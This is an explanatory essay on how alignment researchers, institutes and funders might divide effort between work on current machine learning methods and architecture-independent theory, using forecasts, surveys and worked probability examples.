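# How to divide AI alignment research between current methods and unknown ones

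## The two bets and what it means to divide effort between them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. The systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, and nobody knows for certain how they will work. Some researchers study today's machine learning systems, assuming that the dangerous ones will be larger versions of them. Others look for results that would hold however the dangerous systems work. Anyone who hires researchers, funds them or plans a research career has to decide how to divide effort between the two approaches.

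Definitions of alignment differ a little. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition above and leaves aside whose wishes should count. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) reserves "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. A machine that faithfully served a dictator would meet the first definition but not the second. The first is enough for deciding how to divide effort, since both bets aim to meet at least that standard.

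### The event both bets prepare for

The event is transformative AI, a term from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added three more specific tests and counted AI as transformative if it met any of them:

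- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

None of these requires a humanlike mind. A system that excelled at a few sciences and was poor at everything else could qualify without being artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

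*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects to the comparison with the industrial revolution, saying it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most newcomers imagined something much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or either world war. His chart shows the scale of the change more clearly than it shows which changes would qualify as transformative. Two people who give different odds that current methods will lead to transformative AI may therefore only be disagreeing about what counts. It would help them to agree on one of Karnofsky's three tests before they compare numbers.

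### One example of each kind of work

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, coined the term prosaic AGI in 2016 for general AI built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The term covers more than large language models, and at the time Christiano thought the most likely route was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A prosaic bet is research effort that is useful mainly if transformative AI comes from scaled-up current methods.

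Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did work of this kind. They wanted to train simulated agents on tasks for which it is hard to write down a reward, such as doing a backflip. They used one neural network to choose actions and others to predict how much reward each action deserved. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better of the two. The researchers then fitted the reward predictor to those choices with this rule:

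P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the rule gives a 73% chance that the person prefers clip 1. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the acting network to maximize predicted reward. The agent learned its backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Every learning component was a deep neural network, so the experiment is evidence about such systems.

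A method-independent bet is research meant to apply to any AI architecture. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics on this basis, looking for problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or in a hundred. One of those topics is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that it has not had time to work out.

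Under ordinary probability theory, a conclusion must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which doesn't help a reasoner who has not computed it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Their criterion is roughly that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits against those prices. They give an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that it learns, for instance, to put about 10% on "the nth digit of π is a 7" when n is large. They call the algorithm impractical, since it uses computing resources inefficiently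 and its guarantees hold only in the long run. But the criterion applies to anything that assigns probabilities to sentences, including machines not yet invented.

Prosaic work loses much of its value if the architecture changes, whereas a useful method-independent result, if someone can get one, should help either way. A third possible bet is on one particular architecture that does not exist yet. The hedge, which is the part of a portfolio held in case transformative AI does not come from current methods, can include both this third kind of bet and method-independent work.

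### Architecture and method are separate questions

Christiano and colleagues assumed deep networks and ran experiments, while Garrabrant and colleagues assumed no architecture and proved theorems. These two examples could wrongly suggest that the prosaic bet is always experimental and the hedge always theoretical.

Christiano's own work shows why that is wrong. In 2016 he was working on prosaic AGI almost entirely on paper. He had candidate approaches to alignment but admitted he had no idea how to write code for them, and he thought he would need better ideas before he knew what experiments to run. A year later he was running experiments, still working on prosaic AGI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), one of MIRI's two agendas, also combined theory with current methods. It considered systems broadly similar to modern machine learning but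 sought guarantees that few practitioners would ask for, such as a system that makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

Experiments that assume no architecture are much harder to find. An experiment has to run on a particular system, and applying its result to other systems requires an argument that it holds for them too.

Confusing the two questions leads to miscounting. Imagine an institute with ten researchers, six of them theorists, where four of the theorists study neural networks. A director who counts theorists would put the hedge at six people, but only the two who don't study neural networks are part of it.

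### Four hard cases

Some lines of research are difficult to place even with the two questions kept apart.

| Line of research | Architecture assumed | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | None in the definition; deep networks in some later work | Theory and experiment |
| Mathematics of how neural networks learn | Current methods | Theory, partly checked by experiment |
| Safety of brain-like AI | One specific architecture, not yet invented | Mostly theory, drawing on neuroscience |
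| Proofs about AI behaviour | Depends on the object of the proof | Theory |

An assistance game is a formal model of a machine helping a person whose goals it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human can see. The main lesson is that the human should teach the robot, even if that means less immediate reward. In one example, θ runs from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter). The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

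Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would learn only that θ is above one half. If every value was equally likely beforehand, its best guess would be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this human. If she makes one of each instead, she shows that she values the two about equally, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 3.2 from the robot's choice after losing 0.04 on her own.

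That calculation doesn't depend on how the robot reasons, so the definition belongs on the method-independent side. But it makes the large assumption that the robot's payoff is the human's reward, and the model leaves open how to build a robot for which that is true.

Later researchers used the same model in both practical and theoretical work. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used deep networks to train an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses they want. A simulated builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, it placed or broke 158 and finished 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. This is prosaic work, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest the approach as a replacement for human-feedback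 training in language models. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) returns to theory and presents efficient algorithms with which both players provably learn near-optimal behaviour. Even the 2017 backflip experiment belongs to this family, since Christiano and colleagues describe it as a special case in which the human may only state preferences. A funder therefore cannot assign assistance games as a whole to either bet and has to look at what each applicant plans to do.

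The mathematics of neural networks looks like the work of Garrabrant and colleagues on the page and belongs to the other bet. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on their training data and still behave differently elsewhere, so that testing alone cannot show that a system is safe. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose training could end in a simple solution u that is misaligned or a complex solution v that is aligned and fits the data slightly better. Write L for a solution's average error and λ for its complexity. To a good approximation, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution after n examples are

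(λᵥ − λᵤ) ln n − (Lᵤ − Lᵥ) n

With a complexity gap of 10 and an error gap of 0.01 (invented figures), the simple, misaligned solution remains favoured until about 9,100 examples. The formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and its application to networks trained in practice is still partly a hypothesis.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want to narrow gaps like this. They propose a "learning mechanics" that makes numerical predictions, with every major one tested by experiment, and they name AI safety among their reasons. Their method falls between the two bets, but their work almost certainly belongs with the bet on current architectures because its subject is deep learning. A planner would be mistaken to count it as part of the hedge just because it contains theorems.

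Brain-like AI is a bet on one specific alternative. Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, expects an AGI modelled on the brain to differ from every known algorithm but share much with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In that design, one component picks actions, another evaluates how well things are going, and both use a learned model of the world. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes claims that the alignment problem for such a system has more in common with that of the agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with that of language models. His work counts towards the hedge, but it is not method-independent, since much of it would be of little use if transformative AI came from some third design. The line between the hedge and prosaic work is also blurred. *My research agenda and work* plans to study language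 models to which developers add continuous learning and executive function. Whether those additions amount to a qualitatively new idea is a matter of taste.

Proofs are always theory, but that doesn't determine which bet they serve. Garrabrant and colleagues prove theorems about an idealised reasoner, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove theirs about a game, and the theorems of singular learning theory concern a class of statistical models. Program verification, the practice of proving that a piece of software meets its specification, concerns one actual program. To decide which bet a proof serves, a planner has to ask what object it is about and how that object relates to a real machine. Soares and Fallenstein separate these questions, arguing that researchers can already study what problem a system should solve but can't explain why a particular system solves it until that system exists.

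### Who holds a portfolio

A portfolio here means the fraction of a stated total (researchers, money or hours) that goes to each bet, and it matters a great deal whose portfolio it is.

A researcher who splits a career evenly between the two bets will usually be mediocre at both. An institute can pursue both at once, within the limits of the people it has already hired. A funder can divide its money as finely as it likes but depends on who applies. Nobody sets the division for the field as a whole, which is the sum of the choices that researchers, institutes and funders make.

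Suppose the best split for a field of 100 researchers is 80 on prosaic work and 20 on the hedge. A newcomer should choose between them by marginal value, meaning what the next person adds given who is already there, rather than give the hedge one day a week to match the split. As a simple picture of diminishing returns, let the next researcher add 80 divided by the number already on prosaic work, or 20 divided by the number already on the hedge. At 80 and 20, both come to 1. If the field stands at 95 and 5, they come to 0.84 and 4, so a newcomer equally suited to both adds almost five times as much on the hedge. She should work on it full time, even though its ideal share is only a fifth. If the field stands at 60 and 40, she should do prosaic work instead.

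Few people are equally suited to both kinds of work, and a gifted experimentalist may do more good on the crowded side. Also, if thirty newcomers see the same count and all switch to the neglected side at once, they overshoot the ideal split. A small funder is in much the same position as a single newcomer and can reasonably put everything on the neglected side. But a funder that pays for half the field changes the totals with its own grants, so it has to aim closer to the ideal split.

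Soares and Fallenstein used this marginal reasoning when they drew up their agenda. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it. Their list shows what they thought MIRI should add in 2014, rather than how they would ideally divide the whole field.

A decision-maker at any of these levels can go through the same steps:

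1. Estimate the chance that transformative AI comes from scaled-up current methods and the chance that it comes from something else, using one fixed definition of the event.
2. Estimate how useful each kind of work would be in each scenario. With two bets and two scenarios that makes four estimates, since some prosaic work would survive a change of architecture.
3. Turn the estimates into shares, allowing for diminishing returns.
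4. Compare those shares with the existing split, sorting the work by the architecture it assumes. For an individual or a small funder, the gap between the two matters more than the shares themselves.
5. Revise when the odds change or when other people move.

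## Estimating the chance that current methods lead to transformative AI

A planner's first estimate is the chance that transformative AI, if it arrives, will come from scaled-up current methods. People who argue about that chance are often answering different questions, so it helps to write out exactly what a probability is attached to. Three statements are in common use:

1. The first transformative AI needs no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works.
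2. Language models alone are enough to reach it.
3. The AI systems that later matter most for safety still use current methods.

Language models are one of the current methods, so the probability that current methods are enough for transformative AI should be at least as high as the probability that language models alone are enough. Other current methods could also work without any new idea. For example, an agent that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, without ever reading text, could be transformative. An argument against language models is therefore only a partial argument against current methods.

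Current methods could also produce the first transformative AI and then fall out of use. Systems that can do the work of AI researchers may invent successors that work differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists both new paradigms and AI-led improvement of AI designs among the routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations of people. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first transformative AI is built with current methods and, if it is, a 40% chance that such systems replace those methods before the most dangerous systems appear. The chance that current methods are still in use when the most dangerous systems appear is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

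Whether a planner needs that lower number depends on how many generations of AI human researchers are responsible for aligning. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said he wanted to help people align AI that would help align the next AI, but did not hope to guarantee the whole chain. He thought that after a few large steps, the systems would be so much more capable than their makers that today's work would be obsolete. According to him, MIRI considered itself responsible for more of the chain. A planner who agrees with Christiano can estimate only the chance that current methods lead to the first transformative AI, which is also what most of the published evidence is about.

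### Christiano's estimate

In 2016 Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even if the probability of it was only modest. He thought there was a reasonable chance of prosaic AGI, which he put at more than 10%, though this is a lower bound, not his best guess. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought that over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required people to understand how thinking works.

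To support it, Christiano imagined a forecaster in 1990 being forced to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work. He thought the forecaster could easily have put 10–20% on the cluster of possibilities that Christiano was calling prosaic AGI in 2016. If the forecaster had been asked instead to guess what prosaic AGI would look like, he thought 20–40% on that cluster would have been reasonable. The second range is higher because the request already rules out every route that needs a new idea, so it is not an estimate of the chance that prosaic AGI will happen.

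The exercise gives some reason to think the cluster was a serious candidate well before deep learning succeeded, so belief in it need not rest on recent excitement. But nobody asked a real forecaster in 1990. Christiano picked out the cluster 26 years later, knowing which approaches had prospered, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside. In the 2019 interview he gave no number for prosaic AGI and called it "reasonably likely". He also warned his interviewers that his numbers in that conversation were very made up and would be different if they asked again.

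### How timelines enter

Christiano also thought prosaic AGI much more probable if powerful AI arrives soon, and the reason is simple enough: researchers have less time to find anything else. A planner can therefore split the estimate by date:

P(prosaic) = P(before 2035) × P(prosaic if before 2035) + P(later) × P(prosaic if later)

All of these probabilities assume that transformative AI arrives. Someone who puts a 30% chance on it arriving before 2035, an 80% chance on it being prosaic in that case, and a 30% chance on it being prosaic if it comes later gets an overall chance of prosaic AI of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%. Someone who agrees with both conditional figures but puts 60% on arrival before 2035 gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. With these figures, moving ten points of probability from the later period to the earlier one adds five points to the total. An organisation that changes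 its timelines, as MIRI did in 2017, therefore has to redo this estimate.

News about methods should also change timelines. On the first set of figures, learning for certain that current methods would not lead to transformative AI would cut the chance of its arrival before 2035 from 30% to about 11% (0.06 divided by 0.55). Christiano said in 2019 that such news would shift his timelines a lot, but he had no strong view on whether it would make them shorter or longer.

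The 80% is the most questionable figure because it depends on a new paradigm taking a long time to appear. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If something has lasted t years, the rule puts its chance of lasting at least s more at t / (t + s). The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was nine years old at the time of the post, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine, by 2035. For an advance as large as deep learning, which was 16 years old by Alexander's count, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

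A single interval between discoveries is weak evidence for any rule. The post also offers a counterargument, that laboratories will not risk an unproven approach while more computing power still improves language models. If that is right, transformative AI that arrives early tends to come from current methods, and an estimate of about 80% is defensible.

### Cotra's forecast and what became of it

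*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It more or less assumes that current methods are sufficient, and estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, described the central question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone will be able to afford it.

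Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology. The highest estimate was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had needed about 10²³. She weighted the comparisons, projected how fast the available computation would grow, and estimated when it would meet the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and her median was in the 2050s.

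According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the comparisons and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were much too low. That 10% covers only the amount of computation needed, not the chance that current methods fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected on the question of methods, because he expected somebody to find a new paradigm long before the 2050s.

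Six years later, the dates looked much too late, but the premise had held up rather well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to Cotra's forecast of "effective compute", the available computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Most of the gap came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. With the corrected growth rates, an updated version of her model predicts AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

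According to the post, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred by February 2026. Progress had come from larger data centres and steadily better algorithms. That should raise anyone's probability that current methods are enough to reach transformative AI, though by less than one might think, because a method can improve smoothly for six years and still level off before getting there.

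### Capability gains in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the question of whether scaling will keep producing gains from the question of whether those gains add up to general intelligence, which people tend to confuse. There is strong evidence that the gains are continuing. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth in computation per dollar (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold) to get combined growth of about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. They also report that AI systems recently generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

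Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human would need. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how long a task the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

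It is harder to measure whether such gains are enough. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that performance improves predictably with scale, but argues that benchmark scores do not show that systems meet the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks leave some of those requirements untested. This is a fair objection to a measure like METR's, which covers software. It has less force against recent results in mathematics, medicine and programming, because such broad progress would be surprising if the systems were learning nothing general.

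AI's contribution to AI research is more informative, because doing the work of human scientists is one of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI. Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of self-improvement are arguably already running. Models help to write research code and plan experiments. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose programs and keeps the ones that score best, has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits. But Genewein and colleagues also say that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that self-improvement had barely started to have effects. Because DeepMind has a commercial interest in AlphaEvolve looking good, Genewein and colleagues' caution is more persuasive than their examples.

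The more AI research that systems built with current methods can do, the more likely it is that those methods will lead to the first transformative AI. Such systems would also be more likely to develop a successor that works differently.

### Surveys and sceptics

Sceptics most often cite a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) conducted for a panel report on the future of the field. About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (as quoted in Fortune, 2025).

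Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a verdict on scaling up large language models. The survey's wording covers all current approaches, so the result is broader than the article suggested. But it only concerns scaling, and a researcher who expects current methods to succeed after a few more inventions of the usual kind could also call scaling alone unlikely to work.

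The 76% is the share of respondents who called success "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the chance of failure. If they gave success a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 60%, the average across all respondents would be about 30%. The 76% may also come from a small number of people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example. Two-thirds of respondents worked in universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before most of the gains described above.

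Another answer in the same survey may weaken the prosaic case more. More than 60% of respondents thought any system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would work largely by explicit rules and logic. Building such a system would probably require a new idea, unless a language model that calls a theorem prover counts as half symbolic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is more recent and gives probabilities, but for dates rather than methods. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, give the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile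 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

These dates can go into the timelines calculation, with 2039 as the dividing year and a 25% chance of arrival before it. If the chance that AI is prosaic stays at 80% for early arrival and 30% for late arrival, the total is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 42.5%. The same experts also forecast AI's impact by 2040, and on average they gave a 35% chance that it would be at least as large as agriculture's, which is closer to the meaning of transformative AI used here. If transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, a 35% chance of early arrival gives a total of 47.5%. The experts' dates affect the total less than the conditional figures, which the experts did not supply. Raising the chance that late AI is prosaic from 30% to 50% increases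 the first total to 57.5%.

The AGI question is about what most panelists will come to agree on, so respondents have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised an earlier report after a critic found an error involving a question framed this way.

Yann LeCun is probably the most prominent sceptic. Early in 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. He was rejecting the claim that language models are enough, which has little bearing on whether deep learning is. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes him as thinking that the first AGI may well fall within deep learning, and contrasts him with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. A planner would therefore be wrong to count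 LeCun with Marcus as a sceptic of current methods in general.

### A definition that stretches

Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as large transformers trained on human-generated data and then fine-tuned, after which their parameters are frozen. They also include retrieval, tools, and the extra computation that models now use to reason before answering. They report a relatively broad consensus that this paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI. This does not necessarily count against the bet on current methods, because they treat much longer memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment, as evolutions of the current paradigm. They classify them this way because many researchers are already working on them with frontier-scale models.

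Others distinguish current methods from new ones differently. When OpenAI introduced reasoning before answering in its o1 model, *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, from the US policy think tank SCSP, called it "a new paradigm". *Position* (2026) presents agentic AI, in which models plan, act and use tools, as a way past the bottleneck of scaling single models, while Genewein and colleagues include tool use in the current paradigm. A reader's comment at Astral Codex Ten quotes Byrnes, who expects brain-like AGI, as believing that no modification of language-model training can produce real continual learning.

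The disagreement over labels can change an estimate more than any of the evidence above. The table gives a hypothetical forecaster's beliefs about what the first transformative AI will need.

| What the first transformative AI needs | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the methods of 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| Those methods plus better memory or continual learning | 45% | 55% |
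| A new architecture or training objective within deep learning | 25% | 80% |
| Something outside deep learning | 20% | 100% |

A researcher could truthfully put the chance that current methods suffice at 10%, 55% or 80%, depending on which methods she counts as current. If she says 10% today, but counts continual learning as a current method once a laboratory adds it to its models, her estimate rises to 55% or more. Her case for a hedge then weakens, even though the laboratory has just shown that the earlier methods were missing something. If she does this with every new technique, nothing can ever count as a failure of current methods. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by calling every successful technique a new paradigm and claiming to have been right each time.

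This has probably affected the verdict on Cotra's forecast. "What Happened With Bio Anchors?" concludes that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was too small a change to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. I think most machine learning researchers would agree, but nobody had written down in 2020 how large a shift would have to be.

The remedy is to settle the definition before looking at the evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* first defines its subject as transformer-based language models trained to predict the next piece of text, the dominant design through early 2026, and then considers whether that design could close each gap. This definition is arguably too narrow. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages, often built on reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction, or more. A gap in pure text predictors may therefore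 not exist in the systems that laboratories now build.

A planner could instead count transformative AI as coming from current methods if researchers had published all its major components by October 2026 and most of its ability comes from training large neural networks by gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error. This definition includes reasoning models and tool use, as well as continual learning if it works by a published form of gradient descent. It excludes spiking neurons on brain-inspired hardware and systems whose ability comes mainly from hand-written logic.

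That definition suits someone funding research on neural networks in general. It is too broad for someone funding work that applies only to language models, because it would count a success for LeCun's approach as a success for language models. The definition should cover only the methods the funded research would apply to.

If "current methods" means neural networks, a 60–80% probability that they produce the first transformative AI seems reasonable. Progress since 2020 has not required anything else, and LeCun's main objection is to language models rather than neural networks in general. Two reasons to stay below 80% are that most respondents to the AAAI survey expect a largely symbolic system, and that a median date of 2050 leaves more than two decades for someone to find a better idea. The probability that language models alone are enough should be much lower, because many researchers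 inside the laboratories think important parts are still missing.

A planner should record the estimate with the date, the definition of "current methods" it relies on, and a few examples of techniques that definition excludes. If the definition later has to change, the planner can recalculate the old estimate under the new definition and see how much of the change in the estimate came from evidence.

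## Estimating how useful each kind of research would be

To decide where to put people, a planner needs to estimate how useful each of the two kinds of research would be in each of the two scenarios, which makes four estimates. The scenarios' likelihoods alone are not enough, because work aimed at the likelier scenario may be hopeless and work aimed at the other may help in both.

| | Transformative AI comes from current methods | Transformative AI comes from something else |
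|---|---|---|
| **Prosaic bet** | Can anyone align these systems, and will researchers learn how in time? | How much of the work carries over to a different design? |
| **Method-independent bet** | Do general results apply to large neural networks, and do they add anything to prosaic work? | Will the theory be ready, and will it fit the new design? |

Each estimate combines three probabilities: that researchers finish the work before anyone needs it, that the finished work applies to the systems people build, and that it adds something to what other researchers will have done by then. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier events happening, so a planner can multiply the three. With invented figures of 50%, 40% and 50%, the work has a 10% chance of helping. Published estimates often leave out one or two of these probabilities, and a planner should check which are missing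 before comparing estimates.

An entry in the table can also be negative, because research on how minds work may help people build more powerful AI sooner. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reports that Wei Dai gave this as a reason for abandoning his research on decision theory. The same worry applies to prosaic work.

### Starting before anyone knows the design

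Christiano argued in 2016 that prosaic AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research. An obvious objection was that nobody yet knew which design to align. He replied that existing alignment proposals hardly depended on the missing details, such as the network's architecture or the tricks that make training more stable. He thought any plausible approach that worked for some version of those details would already be a big accomplishment, and researchers could find out afterwards how sensitive it was to changes in them.

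He also gave a limit on how much the missing details could matter. Take the worst case, where every possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and let p be the probability of the likeliest design. A researcher who doesn't know the true design can work as if it were the likeliest one. With probability p she is right, and her hours count for as much as if she had known all along. Otherwise she has wasted them. On average, then,

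value of an uninformed hour ≥ p × value of an informed hour

and knowing the details in advance speeds the work up by a factor of at most 1/p. If the likeliest design has a 25% chance, the factor is at most four, so 100 hours of work now are worth at least 25 informed hours on average. With four equally likely designs she could also spend 25 hours on each. The average is the same, and she is certain to have done some work on the right one.

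The bound assumes that she can list the possible designs, and that alignment is equally hard and equally valuable for each. The first assumption is reasonable for prosaic AGI, which by definition contains no new principle, but much less reasonable for AI in general. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a 50% chance, and the most likely design a 25% chance if prosaic AGI is built, has a one in eight chance of choosing the right design, and the factor rises to eight.

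Knowing the design is also less useful than having the machine. Christiano thought that studying a prosaic AGI might make researchers several times more efficient, but that it wouldn't supply the ideas they lacked. The bound doesn't show that starting now is better than waiting. A funder that can save its money and hire equally good people later might get up to four times as much from that money, if transformative AI doesn't arrive first. The argument for starting now is stronger for researchers, because they can't save their working years for later.

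MIRI also considered which questions researchers could work on immediately. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* divides alignment into three challenges and finds the largest number of currently tractable questions in one of them, designing an agent that reliably pursues any set of objectives at all. But a tractable question may not have a useful answer, and most of the later debate about MIRI's work was about whether the answers would apply.

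### Transfer and leverage

Transfer is the fraction of work done for one scenario that is still useful in the other. Christiano thought it very likely that alignment for prosaic AGI would resemble alignment for whatever people eventually built in important ways, because a new kind of AI would probably still use many of today's techniques. If those techniques cause alignment problems, somebody has to solve them either way. He also thought working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that a new idea was coming.

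In 2019 he told AI Impacts that his approach at the time, iterated amplification, might be totally useless if AI did not come from learning systems, though it might share subproblems with the solution people needed. In iterated amplification, people work with AI assistants to make better judgements than they could alone, then train a new assistant on the results. He thought that even expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, would call for much of the same reasoning. So the insight probably transfers better than the method. A project whose main product is a training procedure should get a lower transfer estimate than one that clarifies what an overseer needs to know.

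Leverage is how much more an hour of work matters in one scenario than in another. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He reasoned that returns diminish, and that many more people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives late. Under the simple assumption that the value of an additional hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent, a factor of ten means that ten times as much work will have been done by the later date.

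The factor has a large effect on the earlier timelines example, in which prosaic AGI had a 45% chance. Counting early arrival (30% likely, and 80% likely to be prosaic) ten times as heavily as late arrival (30% likely to be prosaic) gives

(10 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (10 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 71%

A factor of three gives 58%. Leverage applies to all kinds of research that are ready in time, and it favours the prosaic bet only because early AI is more likely to be prosaic.

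The figure of ten is the weakest part of Christiano's case. He described it as a guess from simple heuristics, and it leaves out the benefit, in the late scenario, of today's researchers training the people who will do the later work. A planner should try several values for it. A planner working in 2026 also has to update the time horizon, since Christiano's 15 years end in 2031.

### Whether anyone can align prosaic AGI

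Some researchers at MIRI thought prosaic work would fail even in the scenario it was meant for, because aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed the most likely way to get an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply before building one.

Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible solution, much as showing that a computer system is unbreakable requires ruling out every attack. He thought the arguments for infeasibility fell far short of that standard. In the AI Impacts interview, he put the chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper, in advance, at one in three or more. He guessed that MIRI's figure was low but above zero.

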